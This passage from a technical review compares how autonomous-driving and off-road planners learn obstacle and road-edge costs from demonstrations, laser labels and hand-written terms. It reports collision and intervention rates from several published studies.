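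On a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh, a safety driver had to intervene seven times when the vehicle used a hand-made cost based on obstacle height. With the learned costs, the driver intervened four times at a bold setting, three at the plain average and four at a cautious setting. Learning from demonstrations helped here, in part because the height-based cost penalised tall grass, which people had driven through when demonstrating. The cautious setting made the vehicle avoid more grass but didn't reduce interventions. Disagreement among the 16 networks can't reveal an error they all share, and they learned from the same drivers.

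*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, replaces most of this system but keeps the maximum-entropy objective. It adds camera features from large pretrained image networks and uses one network instead of 16 to predict a range of possible costs for each cell. It also learns to fill in parts of the map that the sensors haven't seen yet, a task called inpainting. The training targets for this come from sensor data recorded before and after the planning moment, so it needs no human labels.

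Inpainting reduced the distance from the expert's path from 1.77 to 1.39 in a held-out area of the main test site, and from 1.54 to 1.40 at a second site. The researchers then drove a full-size off-road vehicle around a snowy 1.4-kilometre course.

| Cost | Interventions | Of which collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, without inpainting | 4 | 1 |
| Learned, with inpainting | 2 | 2 |
| Learned, with inpainting and CVaR | 1 | 0 |
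| Hand-designed formula over the inpainted map | 1 | 1 |

The training data contained no traffic cones, and with the plain learned cost, the vehicle planned a path straight through cones on the trail. CVaR raised the cost of the uncertain cells enough for the vehicle to go around the cones. In another place, the version without inpainting assigned a low cost to bushes outside the camera's view, and the vehicle drove into a dead end.

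With so few incidents, the order of the methods could easily change in another run. The method in the last row uses a hand-designed formula whose weights Triest and colleagues tuned on demonstrations. At the second site, it matched the expert's path as closely as the learned cost did (1.40 for both). Much of the recent progress seems to come from better maps of what lies ahead, and less from learning a more complicated cost.

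### Learning from driven ground and unlabelled ground

Much of the off-road work now trains a network to estimate traversability, which is whether a vehicle can drive over a patch of ground, instead of using inverse reinforcement learning. Patches that a vehicle has crossed are positive examples. All others are unlabelled because they include both good ground and hazards, so the crossings alone can't distinguish a wall from a drivable lot that the vehicle never entered. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) points out that a robot can't safely drive into obstacles to collect negative examples, and uses LiDAR geometry to label hazards instead.

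Other systems mainly extend the positive examples. *STONE Dataset* (2026) compares the geometry of each patch with the average of the driven ground:

D² = (F − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (F − μ)

F contains three geometric features of the patch, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those features along the driven path. A small D² means the patch looks like ground the robot has crossed. A level verge beside a level road could easily have a small D² too.

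*FLINT* (2026) divides camera images into segments and marks a whole segment as traversable if it overlaps the driven corridor by at least 5%. It treats only the sky as certainly non-traversable, since grass that nobody drove on may still be drivable. This is sensible for an off-road robot, but on a public road, a car pulling onto the verge once could make the method mark the entire verge as traversable.

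Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, use a statistical correction for the unlabelled ground. They combine satellite images and aerial LiDAR with 1,130 kilometres of recorded GPS tracks. If π is the expected share of cells that belong to a drivable corridor, the loss on undrivable cells is approximately

R_U − π · R_P

Here R_U is the average loss from marking the unlabelled cells as undrivable, and R_P is the same loss for the driven cells. If π is 0.3, about 30 of every 100 unlabelled cells should be drivable, and the formula subtracts the loss they would contribute without identifying which cells they are.

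Viswanath and colleagues add rules about geometry. One rule pulls the traversability of a cell with slope s towards exp(−s²/2σ²), which falls to one half at about 30 degrees. Other terms penalise sudden changes in height and surfaces that reflect little laser light, such as water and vegetation.

Viswanath and colleagues then compared pairs of routes between the same endpoints, one that many vehicles had used and one that few had. A useful map should score the popular route higher. The gap in scores was 0.019 with path supervision alone, 0.124 with the LiDAR rules added, and 0.200 with the full set of terms, which also includes mapped roads and past tracks. They conclude that driven paths alone aren't sufficient. However, the 0.019 figure exaggerates the weakness of path supervision, because the path loss trained a separate output of the network and nothing trained the traversability output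 directly. The increase from 0.019 to 0.124 still shows how much the LiDAR rules contribute to the final map.

In field tests, the map kept a robot away from steep embankments, water and quarries. It also made the robot too cautious where grass turned into brush and along the edges of drainage channels. On one route the robot drove 220 metres where a human operator needed 195, partly because it went around lightly wooded ground that the operator crossed. Viswanath and colleagues attribute the caution to a lack of examples of unusual but drivable ground.

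Artificial obstacles can reduce this kind of error. *SyNeT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to insert rocks, logs and tree stumps into a fifth of its training photographs and labelled them as undrivable. These obstacles are a camera counterpart to the collision trajectories from Milton Keynes, but were used in training as well as testing. On real off-road images with human labels, they reduced the share of undrivable pixels that one existing method wrongly accepted from 10.0% to 8.7%, and the share of drivable ground it wrongly rejected from 11.0% to 3.0%. For a second method, the two rates fell from 9.7% to 8.3% and from 6.5% to 4.9%.

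*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) learns costs from the roughness a robot measures while driving, so it can't learn the cost of trees without hitting one. Instead, a person clicks on one tree in an image, and the system assigns a high cost to everything that looks similar. It treats unfamiliar objects as lethal. Over five laps of a course, it needed three or four interventions, depending on its settings, compared with four for a system trained by inverse reinforcement learning on far more data.

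### Which obstacles and edges the costs recover

In these experiments, a learned cost is most reliable when the obstacle looks clearly different from the ground in the input and drivers had a reason to go around it.

| Feature | Cue | Information beyond ordinary demonstrations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, bushes and walls | Height and height variance | None for a higher cost, but collision examples to set a threshold | Consistent across LiDAR studies |
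| Stairs and ramps | Pattern of heights | Pretraining on a hand-made cost gives cleaner results | Selected scenes |
| Holes | Low or missing points | Demonstrations in which drivers avoid them | One study, mostly visual |
| Pavements | Surface class | Semantic labels | Small gain in simulation |
| Unfamiliar objects | Spread of predicted costs | A cautious rule for combining them | A few field runs |
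| Flat verges | Colour and texture | Camera features or surface labels | No separate error rate in the LiDAR-only studies |

The road edge is therefore harder to recover than most obstacles. Height data can reveal a kerb or ditch in the same way as a low wall. Where tarmac meets level grass, however, the height grid contains almost no cue, and a model trained on off-road demonstrations learns that driving on grass is often fine. A road planner needs a camera or a map to detect such an edge. To give the edge a cost, it also needs either demonstrations from drivers who consistently stay on one side or an explicit rule.

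## Moving traffic: how much collision avoidance comes from demonstrations alone

A driver who brakes behind a slow lorry loses time to avoid a collision, so braking is evidence that hitting vehicles has a high cost. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain many such examples, whereas drivers rarely have a comparable reason to leave the road. If a planner can learn any penalty from demonstrations alone, the penalty for hitting other vehicles should be among the easiest to learn.

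Other vehicles move, so the cost has to be high where a vehicle will be in two or three seconds. Several groups have tested how much of this planners learn from demonstrations alone by removing other labels from training and measuring how often the resulting plans collide.

### Removing labels from the Neural Motion Planner

Zeng and colleagues trained versions of NMP without two uses of their annotated vehicle boxes. The first is detection training, in which the shared backbone learns to find vehicles and predict their positions. The second is γ, the extra margin for sampled trajectories that hit a vehicle or break a traffic rule. The table also includes their simplest baseline, which predicts the car's future positions from its past ones, without LiDAR or map input.

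| Planner | Collisions within 2 s | Collisions within 3 s | Plans touching a solid yellow line within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion only | 0.54% | 1.81% | 6.73% |
| NMP, demonstrations only | 0.23% | 1.42% | 3.85% |
| NMP with detection training | 0.29% | 1.40% | 3.26% |
| NMP with detection training and γ | 0.09% | 0.78% | 2.99% |

Adding γ to a planner that already had detection training reduced collisions within three seconds by 44%, and those within two seconds by about two-thirds. Detection training without γ made almost no difference to collisions. This suggests that the network could already recognise vehicles well enough, but that the distance margin did too little to make it assign them a high cost. Detection training reduced line touching more than γ did, even though the boxes contain no information about lines, perhaps because it improved the backbone's features in general.

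Zeng and colleagues didn't train a version with γ but without detection training, so we don't know whether γ would work as well on its own. They also give one figure per version, without a spread over repeated training runs, so the difference between 1.42% and 1.40% could be chance. Results can vary a lot between runs. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026), DrivoR with added segmentation and detection guidance scored 43.9 in one training run and between 46.6 and 49.9 in four others.

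The baseline without sensors collided in only 1.81% of plans. The car's recent speed reflects the human driver's reaction to traffic, so continuing the same motion is usually safe for a few seconds. A collision rate of 1% or 2% is therefore weak evidence that a planner has learned an obstacle penalty. The version of NMP trained only on demonstrations collided less often than this baseline, particularly within two seconds, where its rate was less than half as high. It seems to have learned some avoidance from the demonstrations alone, and adding the labels removed almost half of the remaining collisions.

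### What these percentages leave out

Every version of NMP receives an HD map with the lane boundaries and their types, so the line-touching figures measure how well the planner avoids touching lines it has been given.

Touching a line is also different from leaving the road. In North America, where Zeng and colleagues recorded their data, a solid yellow line usually separates opposing traffic, so a car can touch it and stay on the road, or drive off the right-hand edge without touching it.

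Plans chosen with the hand-made baseline cost collided 2.21% of the time, more often than plans from the version trained on demonstrations alone. This is only weak evidence that demonstrations work better than rules, because the hand-made cost lacks the clearance around detected objects and the reward for progress that an engineer would normally add. Without that clearance, if the planner reads only the cell under the car's centre, a candidate that scrapes along a parked car can score the same as one in the middle of an empty lane.

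The other vehicles in the test repeat their recorded movements. If a plan brakes harder than the human did, the recorded car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Pulling out in front of a car whose driver would have given way also counts as a collision. Both effects make the absolute collision rates hard to interpret. They also favour plans that stay close to the human's, so they probably don't explain the benefit of γ, which moves plans away from simple imitation.

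### Obstacle labels from later laser sweeps

Annotating vehicle boxes is expensive, and the boxes in this dataset don't cover bollards, trees or walls. *Safe Local Motion Planning with Self-Supervised Freespace Forecasting* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses raycasting to compute labels from the recording itself. Hu had already applied raycasting to object detection in the 2019 work on hidden space.

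For each planning moment, their program takes the LiDAR sweeps recorded over the next three seconds. It discards the points that lie on the ground, then traces the remaining beams across a BEV grid to mark each cell as free, occupied or unknown at each moment. The program then adds a penalty to the margin:

m(s) = distance from the driver's trajectory + γ · number of occupied cells that s enters

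The later sweeps serve only as training labels. When the car drives, the network still has to predict the costs from past sweeps.

A later beam that bounces off a bollard adds γ to the margin of any candidate trajectory that passes through the bollard, with no human annotation. Flat verges add no such penalty because the program has discarded the ground points.

Hu and colleagues rebuilt NMP for nuScenes without a map and trained it with different margins. With demonstrations alone, 2.76% of its plans collided within three seconds. Adding the penalty γ for the boxes around vehicles and other objects reduced this to 2.34%, and using free space instead reduced it to 2.17%. Penalising both the boxes and the space hidden behind them gave the lowest rate, 1.45%, by training the planner to stay out of areas where something could be hidden.

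The same LiDAR information had a larger effect when Hu and colleagues used it outside the margin. They trained a separate network to forecast free space and added its output to the cost map of the planner trained on demonstrations alone, which reduced the collision rate from 2.76% to 1.64%. They suspect that the margin loss wastes much of the information because each update corrects only the worst candidate. The forecast helped this much only when its training concentrated on cells that the car could reach. When training was spread over the whole grid, the rate was 2.43%.

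They also ran a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, using an existing planner that outputs a trajectory directly. The car braked whenever the forecast showed an obstacle at the planner's next target position. In a town and weather not used for training, the share of completed routes rose from 62% to 73% in regular traffic and from 39% to 44% in dense traffic. On empty streets it fell from 70% to 66%, probably because of false alarms. Some of the avoided collisions became timeouts, in which the car stayed safe but didn't reach its destination in time.

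### Forecasting occupancy instead of free space

Free space depends on both the scene and the scanner's position. When a car drives past a parked van, the hidden area behind the van changes shape even though nothing else has moved. So a network that forecasts free space has to predict the car's own movement as well as that of other road users.

Khurana and colleagues avoid this by forecasting occupancy, the probability z that a cell contains something at a given time. Nobody has labels for true occupancy, so they convert the forecast into the sweep that a scanner would record. The recording provides the scanner's later positions. For the k-th cell along a beam,

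predicted free space = 1 − max(z₁, …, z_k)

If the first four cells have occupancies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, their predicted free-space values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the real beam passed through the third cell and hit something in the fourth, training lowers the occupancy of the third cell and raises that of the fourth. Every step in the calculation is differentiable, so training can use the error in the predicted sweep to adjust the occupancy network directly.

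For planning, they add the forecast to a learned cost:

cost of a cell = learned residual + α · occupancy

They set α in advance, so part of the obstacle penalty in this planner is an explicit term whose size doesn't come from the demonstrations.

The table gives results three seconds ahead. Box collisions count any overlap with the car's outline, while point collisions count only the planned position. Distance is how far the planned position is from the human's position. The ONCE planners in the table were trained on 8,000 samples.

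| Training | nuScenes: box | nuScenes: point | nuScenes: distance | ONCE: box | ONCE: point | ONCE: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 1.95% | 0.35% | 2.47 m | 2.47% | 1.02% | 3.33 m |
| With free-space penalty | 1.07% | 0.04% | 2.54 m | 1.84% | 0.78% | 4.15 m |
| With free-space penalty and forecast occupancy | 0.88% | 0.03% | 2.78 m | 2.79% | 0.74% | 4.43 m |
| With object labels (simplified NMP) | 0.87% | not given | 2.67 m | 2.54% | 1.06% | 4.45 m |

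On nuScenes, the free-space penalty reduced box collisions by 45%. With forecast occupancy added, the collision rate matched that of a planner trained on human-labelled objects. Most of the benefit of object labels could therefore be obtained from the laser data, but not from the driver's demonstrations alone.

Hu and colleagues found a smaller benefit on the same dataset, where using free space reduced collisions by about a fifth. Their test scenes were different, and their demonstration-only planner collided more often to begin with. It is therefore clearer that free space helps than how much it helps.

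The ONCE results are less clear. The free-space penalty helped, but the full method had more box collisions than demonstrations alone, and so did the planner with object labels. Khurana and colleagues say they didn't tune the method's settings for ONCE. The full method still did best on point collisions, which its loss targets. The percentages are consistent with about 2,800 test plans, so the difference between 2.47% and 2.79% would be only nine plans.

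Laser labels need no human annotation, so Khurana and colleagues could also train on 94,000 samples, most of them unannotated. The full method's distance error fell to 2.90 metres and its box collision rate to 2.47%, which they compare with 2.54% for the planner trained on 8,000 labelled samples. But a planner trained on demonstrations alone had already reached 2.47% with 8,000 samples, and they don't report one trained on the larger set. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from laser labels and how much from training on more driving data. On the larger set, a version that used the occupancy cost directly during training had a lower collision rate of 1.94%.

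### Why the closest plan is often not the safest

In both nuScenes studies, the planner trained on demonstrations alone stayed closer to the human's trajectory than the versions with an added collision penalty, but collided most often. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern with their network that outputs a trajectory directly.

Distance from the driver's trajectory measures the size of an error but not its direction. If a driver stops two metres behind a lorry, a plan that stops six metres earlier is harmless, but it counts as a larger error than a plan that goes three metres too far and hits the lorry.

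Adding a collision penalty can reverse that ranking, and the safer plans are often further from the human driver's. Drivers differ in how early they brake and how much room they leave, so a plan can be several metres from the recorded one without being worse.

Distance from the human's trajectory and collisions can also rise or fall together. Plans chosen by Zeng and colleagues' hand-made cost were further from the human's trajectory than NMP's and collided more. On ONCE, increasing the training data from 2,000 to 94,000 samples reduced both distance and collisions. On nuScenes, Khurana and colleagues improved both without changing the margin, by training the planner to forecast free space as an extra task. Collisions fell from 1.95% to 1.29% and distance from 2.47 to 2.30 metres. Distance can help identify a poor planner, but it is much less useful for choosing between two decent ones.

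### Cost maps over time for dense traffic

Maximum-entropy training can also produce a separate cost map for each future moment. In *Spatiotemporal Costmap Inference for MPC via Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Isele and colleagues (2022) trained such maps on 215 human lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway. Their network takes an image of the target lane and nearly error-free top-down images of the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles. It outputs 30 cost maps covering the next three seconds.

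Lee and colleagues deal with sparse feedback by adding a loss that raises the cost of every cell that neither the driver nor the model visits. This removes the false obstacles and noise that Wulfmeier and colleagues had found in their maps, but it also gives an empty, safe lane a high cost if nobody uses it in that situation. The resulting cost map is closer to a forecast of where a human would be at each moment than to a map of hazards.

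They tested the maps in closed loop in CARLA, with 20 other vehicles around the car and 50 runs per method.

| Method | Completed | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cost map without time | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with a target speed | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| Cost maps over time, optimised directly | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Cost maps over time, converted to waypoints | 82% | 18% | 0% |
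| The same waypoints, with a collision check | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Hand-designed cost with predicted traffic | 86% | 14% | 0% |

A single map can't indicate when the car should enter a gap, and Lee and colleagues attribute its failures largely to this. However, the version with maps over time also used the target lane and the new loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

Demonstrations alone produced a planner about as good as the hand-designed one, but it still collided in nearly a fifth of runs, even though the simulated drivers slowed down when the car cut in. The collision check assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed and stops the car from carrying out the part of a plan that would hit one. This simple, explicit rule reduced the number of runs with collisions from nine to two, so it supplied much of the final safety. Lee and colleagues note that their maps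 become wrong when the car is in a situation unlike the recordings, which they connect with learning only from successful drives.

### Imitation and rules in newer trajectory scorers

Abouelazm and colleagues include a counterpart of γ in their training margin. The margin rises sharply if a candidate hits something or leaves the drivable area, no matter how close it is to the expert's trajectory. Each update corrects several of the worst candidates instead of one, which addresses the weakness Hu and colleagues suspected.

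*End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (2025) describes WoTE, a planner that gives each of 256 candidate trajectories two kinds of score. One kind predicts how close the candidate is to the human's trajectory compared with the other candidates. The other predicts a rule checker's results for collisions, drivable area, comfort and progress. The researchers tested the planner on NAVSIM using only one kind of score at a time to choose trajectories.

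| Scores used to choose | Avoiding collisions | Staying in the drivable area | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.9 | 92.5 | 83.5 |
| Rules only | 96.5 | 94.7 | 83.6 |
| Both | 98.0 | 94.7 | 85.6 |

Imitation was better than the rules at avoiding collisions but worse at keeping the car on the road. This fits the idea that drivers reveal more about other vehicles, which they react to all the time, than about road edges. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when a scorer trained on rule labels chose among MeanFuser's candidates. The drivable-area score rose from 97.0 to 98.0, but the collision score fell slightly, from 98.6 to 98.2.

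Neither result shows what demonstrations achieve alone. WoTE changed the score weights only after training, so the network that predicts the imitation score had already learned from rule labels and labelled maps of the scene. A stricter test would retrain the whole planner without those labels.

The quality of the demonstrations also matters. CLAP-AD, the planner in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), chooses its speed with a collision criterion instead of copying the expert's speed. On the later version of NAVSIM, this approach raised the collision score from 96.6 to 98.8 in the first stage and from 79.9 to 90.3 in the second, where simulated traffic reacts to the car. The criterion doesn't account for all of the improvement, because in tests with another planner, UniAD, it helped only with a network head designed to use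 it.

The advantage over imitation appeared when the demonstrations came from humans or from a driver trained by reinforcement learning. When they came from PDM-Lite, a program that drives by explicit rules, the demonstrations already reflected those rules, and copying the expert's speed worked about as well.

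## Writing road and obstacle terms into the cost

NMP's network outputs the cost of every cell directly, without separate terms for particular hazards. Designers can instead write separate terms for overlapping an object, crossing the road edge, and braking hard. Training then sets the weight of each term and fits the model that estimates the terms' inputs, such as where other vehicles will be.

### Obstacles as predicted occupancy

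Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, built the planner P3 this way. Like NMP, it takes LiDAR sweeps and an HD map. Its network predicts the probability that a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist will occupy each 40-centimetre cell at each half-second over the next five seconds. It separates vehicles into subclasses such as parked, oncoming and crossing the planned route, because a parked car needs less clearance than one about to cross. Further layers predict road users hidden from view.

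The obstacle part of the cost adds two terms for each class c at each time step t:

safety cost = Σₜ Σ_c [w_c · o_c(t) + u_c · n_c(t) · v(t)]

Here o_c(t) is the highest probability of class c in any cell under the car's outline, n_c(t) is the same for an outline widened by a safety margin, and v(t) is the car's speed. Training sets the weights w_c and u_c. If u_c is 1 and n_c(t) is 0.2 for pedestrians, passing at 15 metres per second adds 3 to the cost, and passing at 5 adds 1. The second term therefore favours slowing down near places that may be occupied.

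Other terms use the map to penalise crossing lane and road boundaries, straying from the lane centre, speeding, and passing a red light or stop sign. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration, jerk and sharp curves. A progress term lowers the cost of trajectories that get further along the lane, and a route term counts the lane changes needed to get back to the planned lanes. To account for what happens after the five seconds, another term penalises ending the trajectory so fast that the car would have to brake hard for an upcoming light.

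Sadat and colleagues train the weights with a margin loss like NMP's, including an extra margin for collisions. They update each weight by multiplication:

new w = w · exp(−αg)

where α is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss. Since the exponential is always positive, a weight that starts positive stays positive. Training can shrink the road-boundary weight towards zero, but it can't turn the penalty into a reward. The designers have decided that crossing the road edge is bad, and the demonstrations affect only how bad.

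In the open-loop test, all planners used the same recordings of careful urban driving:

| Planner | Collisions within 3 s | Collisions within 5 s | Distance from human at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct output of a trajectory | 4.33% | 12.29% | 3.37 m |
| NMP | 0.72% | 5.22% | 5.61 m |
| Written terms, with separately trained detection and prediction | 0.40% | 2.94% | 3.80 m |
| P3 | 0.17% | 1.78% | 3.34 m |

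P3 had the fewest collisions and stayed closest to the human driver's path. The comparison with NMP changes several things at once, including the area of the car that the planner checks. In a narrower test, a variant kept the written terms and the joint training of the whole system, but predicted a set of trajectories for each detected object instead of occupancy. This variant collided in 2.21% of plans, so occupancy accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement.

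The closed-loop test had 80 simulated scenes in which one or two hidden vehicles moved into the car's path and did not react to it. P3 collided in 9.8% of runs, and the version with predicted trajectories collided in 18.5%. P3's average speed was only slightly lower (8.6 against 9.1), so it didn't avoid collisions mainly by driving slowly. Sadat and colleagues don't report a road-departure rate, and a low rate would be hard to interpret because P3's candidates are lane-based.

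### Predicting the road edge without a map

Casas, Sadat and Urtasun (2021), in *MP3*, removed the HD map from the planner's input. Their network predicts an online map from LiDAR: the probability that each cell is drivable, the distance and direction to the nearest lane the car may use, and the position of junctions. The cost of leaving the road at one point of a trajectory is

off-road cost = max [1 − P(drivable)], over the cells under the car

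If three wheels are on cells with a probability of 0.99 and the fourth is on a cell with a probability of 0.6, the cost before weighting is 0.4. Another term multiplies the car's speed by the uncertainty of the lane prediction, so slowing down reduces the cost where the lanes are unclear.

The training labels for this map come from HD maps, so the model doesn't have to learn where the road ends from the demonstrations. Casas and colleagues use the demonstrations to train the cost weights in a second stage, with the map network frozen. The candidates also come from human driving. The planner looks up recorded manoeuvres that began at a similar speed, acceleration and curvature, then replays their steering and acceleration from the car's current position. Many of these lead off the road in the new scene, so the cost function has to reject them.

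The closed-loop figures below come from 164 difficult simulated scenarios of 18 seconds each. Each figure is the average distance driven per event, so higher is better.

| Planner | Open loop: off the road within 5 s | Open loop: collisions within 5 s | Closed loop: metres per road departure | Closed loop: metres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct output of a trajectory | 4.46% | 9.54% | 36 | 44 |
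| Cost volume trained with a softmax | 0.28% | 6.95% | 288 | 128 |
| NMP | 0.00% | 5.18% | 722 | 332 |
| MP3 | 0.42% | 2.07% | 1,136 | 1,037 |
| MP3 given the true map and route | – | – | 1,822 | 685 |

In open loop, NMP never left the road, even though its cost has no drivable-area term, and MP3 did slightly worse. Casas and colleagues point out that plans starting from the expert's position very rarely leave the road. In closed loop, MP3 went about 60% further between departures than NMP, but there were few departures. If the average speed was 10 metres per second, all the scenarios together would cover about 30 kilometres, with roughly 26 departures for MP3 and 41 for NMP. This is modest evidence that writing a road term into the cost helps, and it is much weaker than the evidence for the obstacle terms.

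The last row separates errors in the map from errors elsewhere. With the true map, departures became rarer but did not stop. Some may have happened because no good candidate was available, and others because the off-road term was too small to outweigh the rest of the cost. A learned weight is finite, so crossing even a perfectly located road edge only adds to the cost. Collisions became more frequent with the true map and route because, according to Casas and colleagues, swerving off the route is sometimes the easier way to avoid one.

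### The weights depend on the demonstrations

P3 and MP3 compute occupancy for the whole grid, whereas QuAD saves computation by querying it only where the candidate trajectories go. QuAD's network can also use features from anywhere in the scene, while a convolutional network can use only those within a limited distance of each cell. This matters at motorway speed, where a vehicle that will reach a cell in five seconds may now be 150 to 200 metres away.

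In Biswas and colleagues' difficult motorway scenarios, which include cut-ins, merges and blocked lanes, QuAD collided in 2.1% of closed-loop runs, P3 in 6.8% and NMP in 14.2%. The share of plans that would have hit another vehicle rose from 0% in open loop to 1.0% in closed loop for QuAD, and from 1.4% to 8.3% for P3. The violation rate, which doesn't count road departures separately, was 8.4% for QuAD and 11.6% for P3.

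Biswas and colleagues then kept the terms and the occupancy network fixed and changed only the driving used to train the weights:

| Driving used to train the weights | Collisions, difficult scenarios | Collisions, ordinary scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult scenarios only | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Half difficult, half ordinary | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary scenarios only | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Weights learned from ordinary driving were far worse, even in ordinary scenarios. One likely reason is that in light traffic the expert seldom has to choose between making progress and avoiding a collision, so a small collision weight fits its behaviour well enough. Even a cost with a collision term needs demonstrations in which drivers have something to gain by taking a risk.

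The expert here is also a program. It receives the other vehicles' positions and current plans, and chooses among candidates using hand-tuned costs for collisions, lane boundaries and progress. Learning the weights therefore partly recovers another hand-written cost, and the result may not hold for human demonstrations.

### A missed object costs nothing

Suppose a car has broken down ahead. Driving on would overlap that car at one time step, the collision weight is 100, and braking adds 12 to the cost for lost progress and comfort. The planner's choice depends on the probability that its network assigns to the broken-down car. A conventional detector first discards any object whose probability is below a threshold, here 0.5.

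| Predicted probability | Cost of driving on, using the probability | Cost of driving on, using the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90: the planner brakes | 100: the planner brakes |
| 0.3 | 30: the planner brakes | 0: the planner drives on |
| 0.05 | 5: the planner drives on | 0: the planner drives on |
| 0 | 0: the planner drives on | 0: the planner drives on |

The second row shows the advantage of P3's approach, which passes doubtful objects on to the planner. In the third row, raising the weight to 1,000 would make the car brake, because driving on would then cost 50. But the car would also brake for a patch of empty road with a false probability of 0.02, which would cost 20. Changing the weight doesn't help in the last row.

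Even a perfectly trained network can give an obstacle an occupancy probability near zero. P3's occupancy classes cover only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so if a tree has fallen across the lane, the correct label for all three classes is "not occupied", and driving into the tree would add no collision cost. NMP's free-form cost volume can learn to penalise such an object if drivers in the recordings went around similar ones. Errors about the road edge also carry over into the cost. If MP3's network gives a verge a 0.95 probability of being drivable, driving onto it adds only 0.05 before weighting.

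### Discarding candidates before scoring

DriveIRL's hand-written filter removes unsafe candidates before its maximum-entropy scorer, trained on 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas, ranks the rest.

The filter's braking test assumes that the vehicle ahead slows at 3.5 metres per second squared, while the autonomous car starts braking a second later and builds up to only 2.5. If both are moving at 15 metres per second, the vehicle ahead stops after 32 metres and the car after about 65. The car must therefore start about 35 metres behind to keep the required 1.5 metres between them. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe this as a recursive guarantee, meaning that after each second of driving the car can still stop safely.

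In dense city traffic, drivers often follow more closely than that. If the gap is 25 metres, the filter removes the candidate that keeps a steady speed, and the car has to slow down. Phan-Minh and colleagues measured the effect by removing the filter in 3,000 simulated test scenarios:

| Version | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.971 | 0.815 |
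| Without filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.986 | 0.830 |

The filter reduced collisions and tailgating by about two-thirds, but it also slightly reduced progress and comfort. Even without the filter, collisions were less frequent with the scorer than with a standard car-following formula (0.005), so much of the safety came from the learned cost function.

They also drove both versions on the Las Vegas Strip with a safety operator on board. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones. Two such takeovers are too few to show that the filter made the difference.

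The filter applies only to what the car has detected, so it can't account for a vehicle that the detector misses. It also checks only the distance to the road user ahead, so it does nothing to keep the car on the road.

### Putting the boundary into training

Some recent planners output a trajectory directly and have no cost function to which engineers could add a road term. Their developers can add the term to the training loss instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SV-WAM*, did this for a world action model, a generative network that learns to predict future video and the car's own movements together. During training, a map supplies the signed distance from any point to the edge of the drivable area:

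Φ = distance to the nearest non-drivable cell − distance to the nearest drivable cell

Φ is positive on the road and negative off it. The sign determines which way training moves the trajectory. *PhysWAM* (2026), which uses similar losses for obstacles and the drivable area, explains that with an unsigned distance, training would push a trajectory that had already entered an obstacle further in, because distance from the edge grows towards the centre.

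Wang and colleagues simulate how a controller would follow the planned trajectory, which gives 60 positions of the car. They then look up Φ at its four corners each time. A corner at signed distance d receives the penalty

ℓ(d) = β log(1 + exp((m − d)/β))

with a margin m of 0.2 metres and a smoothness β of 0.2. The penalty is 0.004 for a corner one metre inside the road, 0.26 at the edge and 0.71 half a metre outside. A plain average over all 240 corner positions would almost hide a single bad one. If one corner is half a metre outside and the rest are a metre inside, the average is 0.007. Wang and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the maximum, which gives 0.18.

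On NAVSIM's standard test scenes, adding this loss raised the drivable-area score from 95.6 to 98.6, so the share of plans leaving the road fell by about two-thirds. The finished planner is less reliable away from the human's path. On a harder set of scenes, it scored 94.9 from the recorded positions but 75.8 from shifted ones. Wang and colleagues don't report results without the loss on these scenes, so we don't know how much it helps there.

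Other planners use variations of the same idea. *DRIFT* (2026) adds a boundary loss because imitation alone was only weakly sensitive to the road edge and sometimes put points slightly outside it. Points off the road receive a constant penalty, which does not indicate which way to move them, so the pull back onto the road comes from the expert's trajectory. *ReflectDrive-2* (2026) predicts a probability for each position and, only during training, penalises the probability p assigned to an off-road cell in proportion to −log(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

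A driver may also pass closer to an obstacle than the designer's margin allows. In that case, *PhysWAM* reduces the required clearance to the distance the driver kept, so the recorded trajectory never incurs a loss. However, this means that a driver's careless pass is also accepted as good driving.

These losses apply only during training. P3 computes its road term for every candidate while driving, whereas SV-WAM's network has only learned to produce trajectories with low loss on its training scenes.

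### Inspectability, brittleness and caution

Explicit terms make failures easier to trace. If MP3 leaves the road, an engineer can check whether the network misclassified the verge as road or whether another term outweighed a correct prediction. Casas and colleagues could run their test with the true map only because the map enters the cost separately. Biswas and colleagues could likewise remove one term at a time from QuAD's cost. The collision rate rose by 5.3 percentage points when they removed the collision term, and the share of runs that reached their goal fell by 15 points when they removed the progress term, so the cost needs a progress term to balance the cautious ones.

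The more transparent planners, P3, MP3 and QuAD, all collided less than NMP in the published comparisons. However, overlapping teams developed all four planners and tested them on their own datasets and simulators. Written terms are also limited to what their designers listed and the network recognises, and a test set drawn from the same list of object types is unlikely to expose a missing type.

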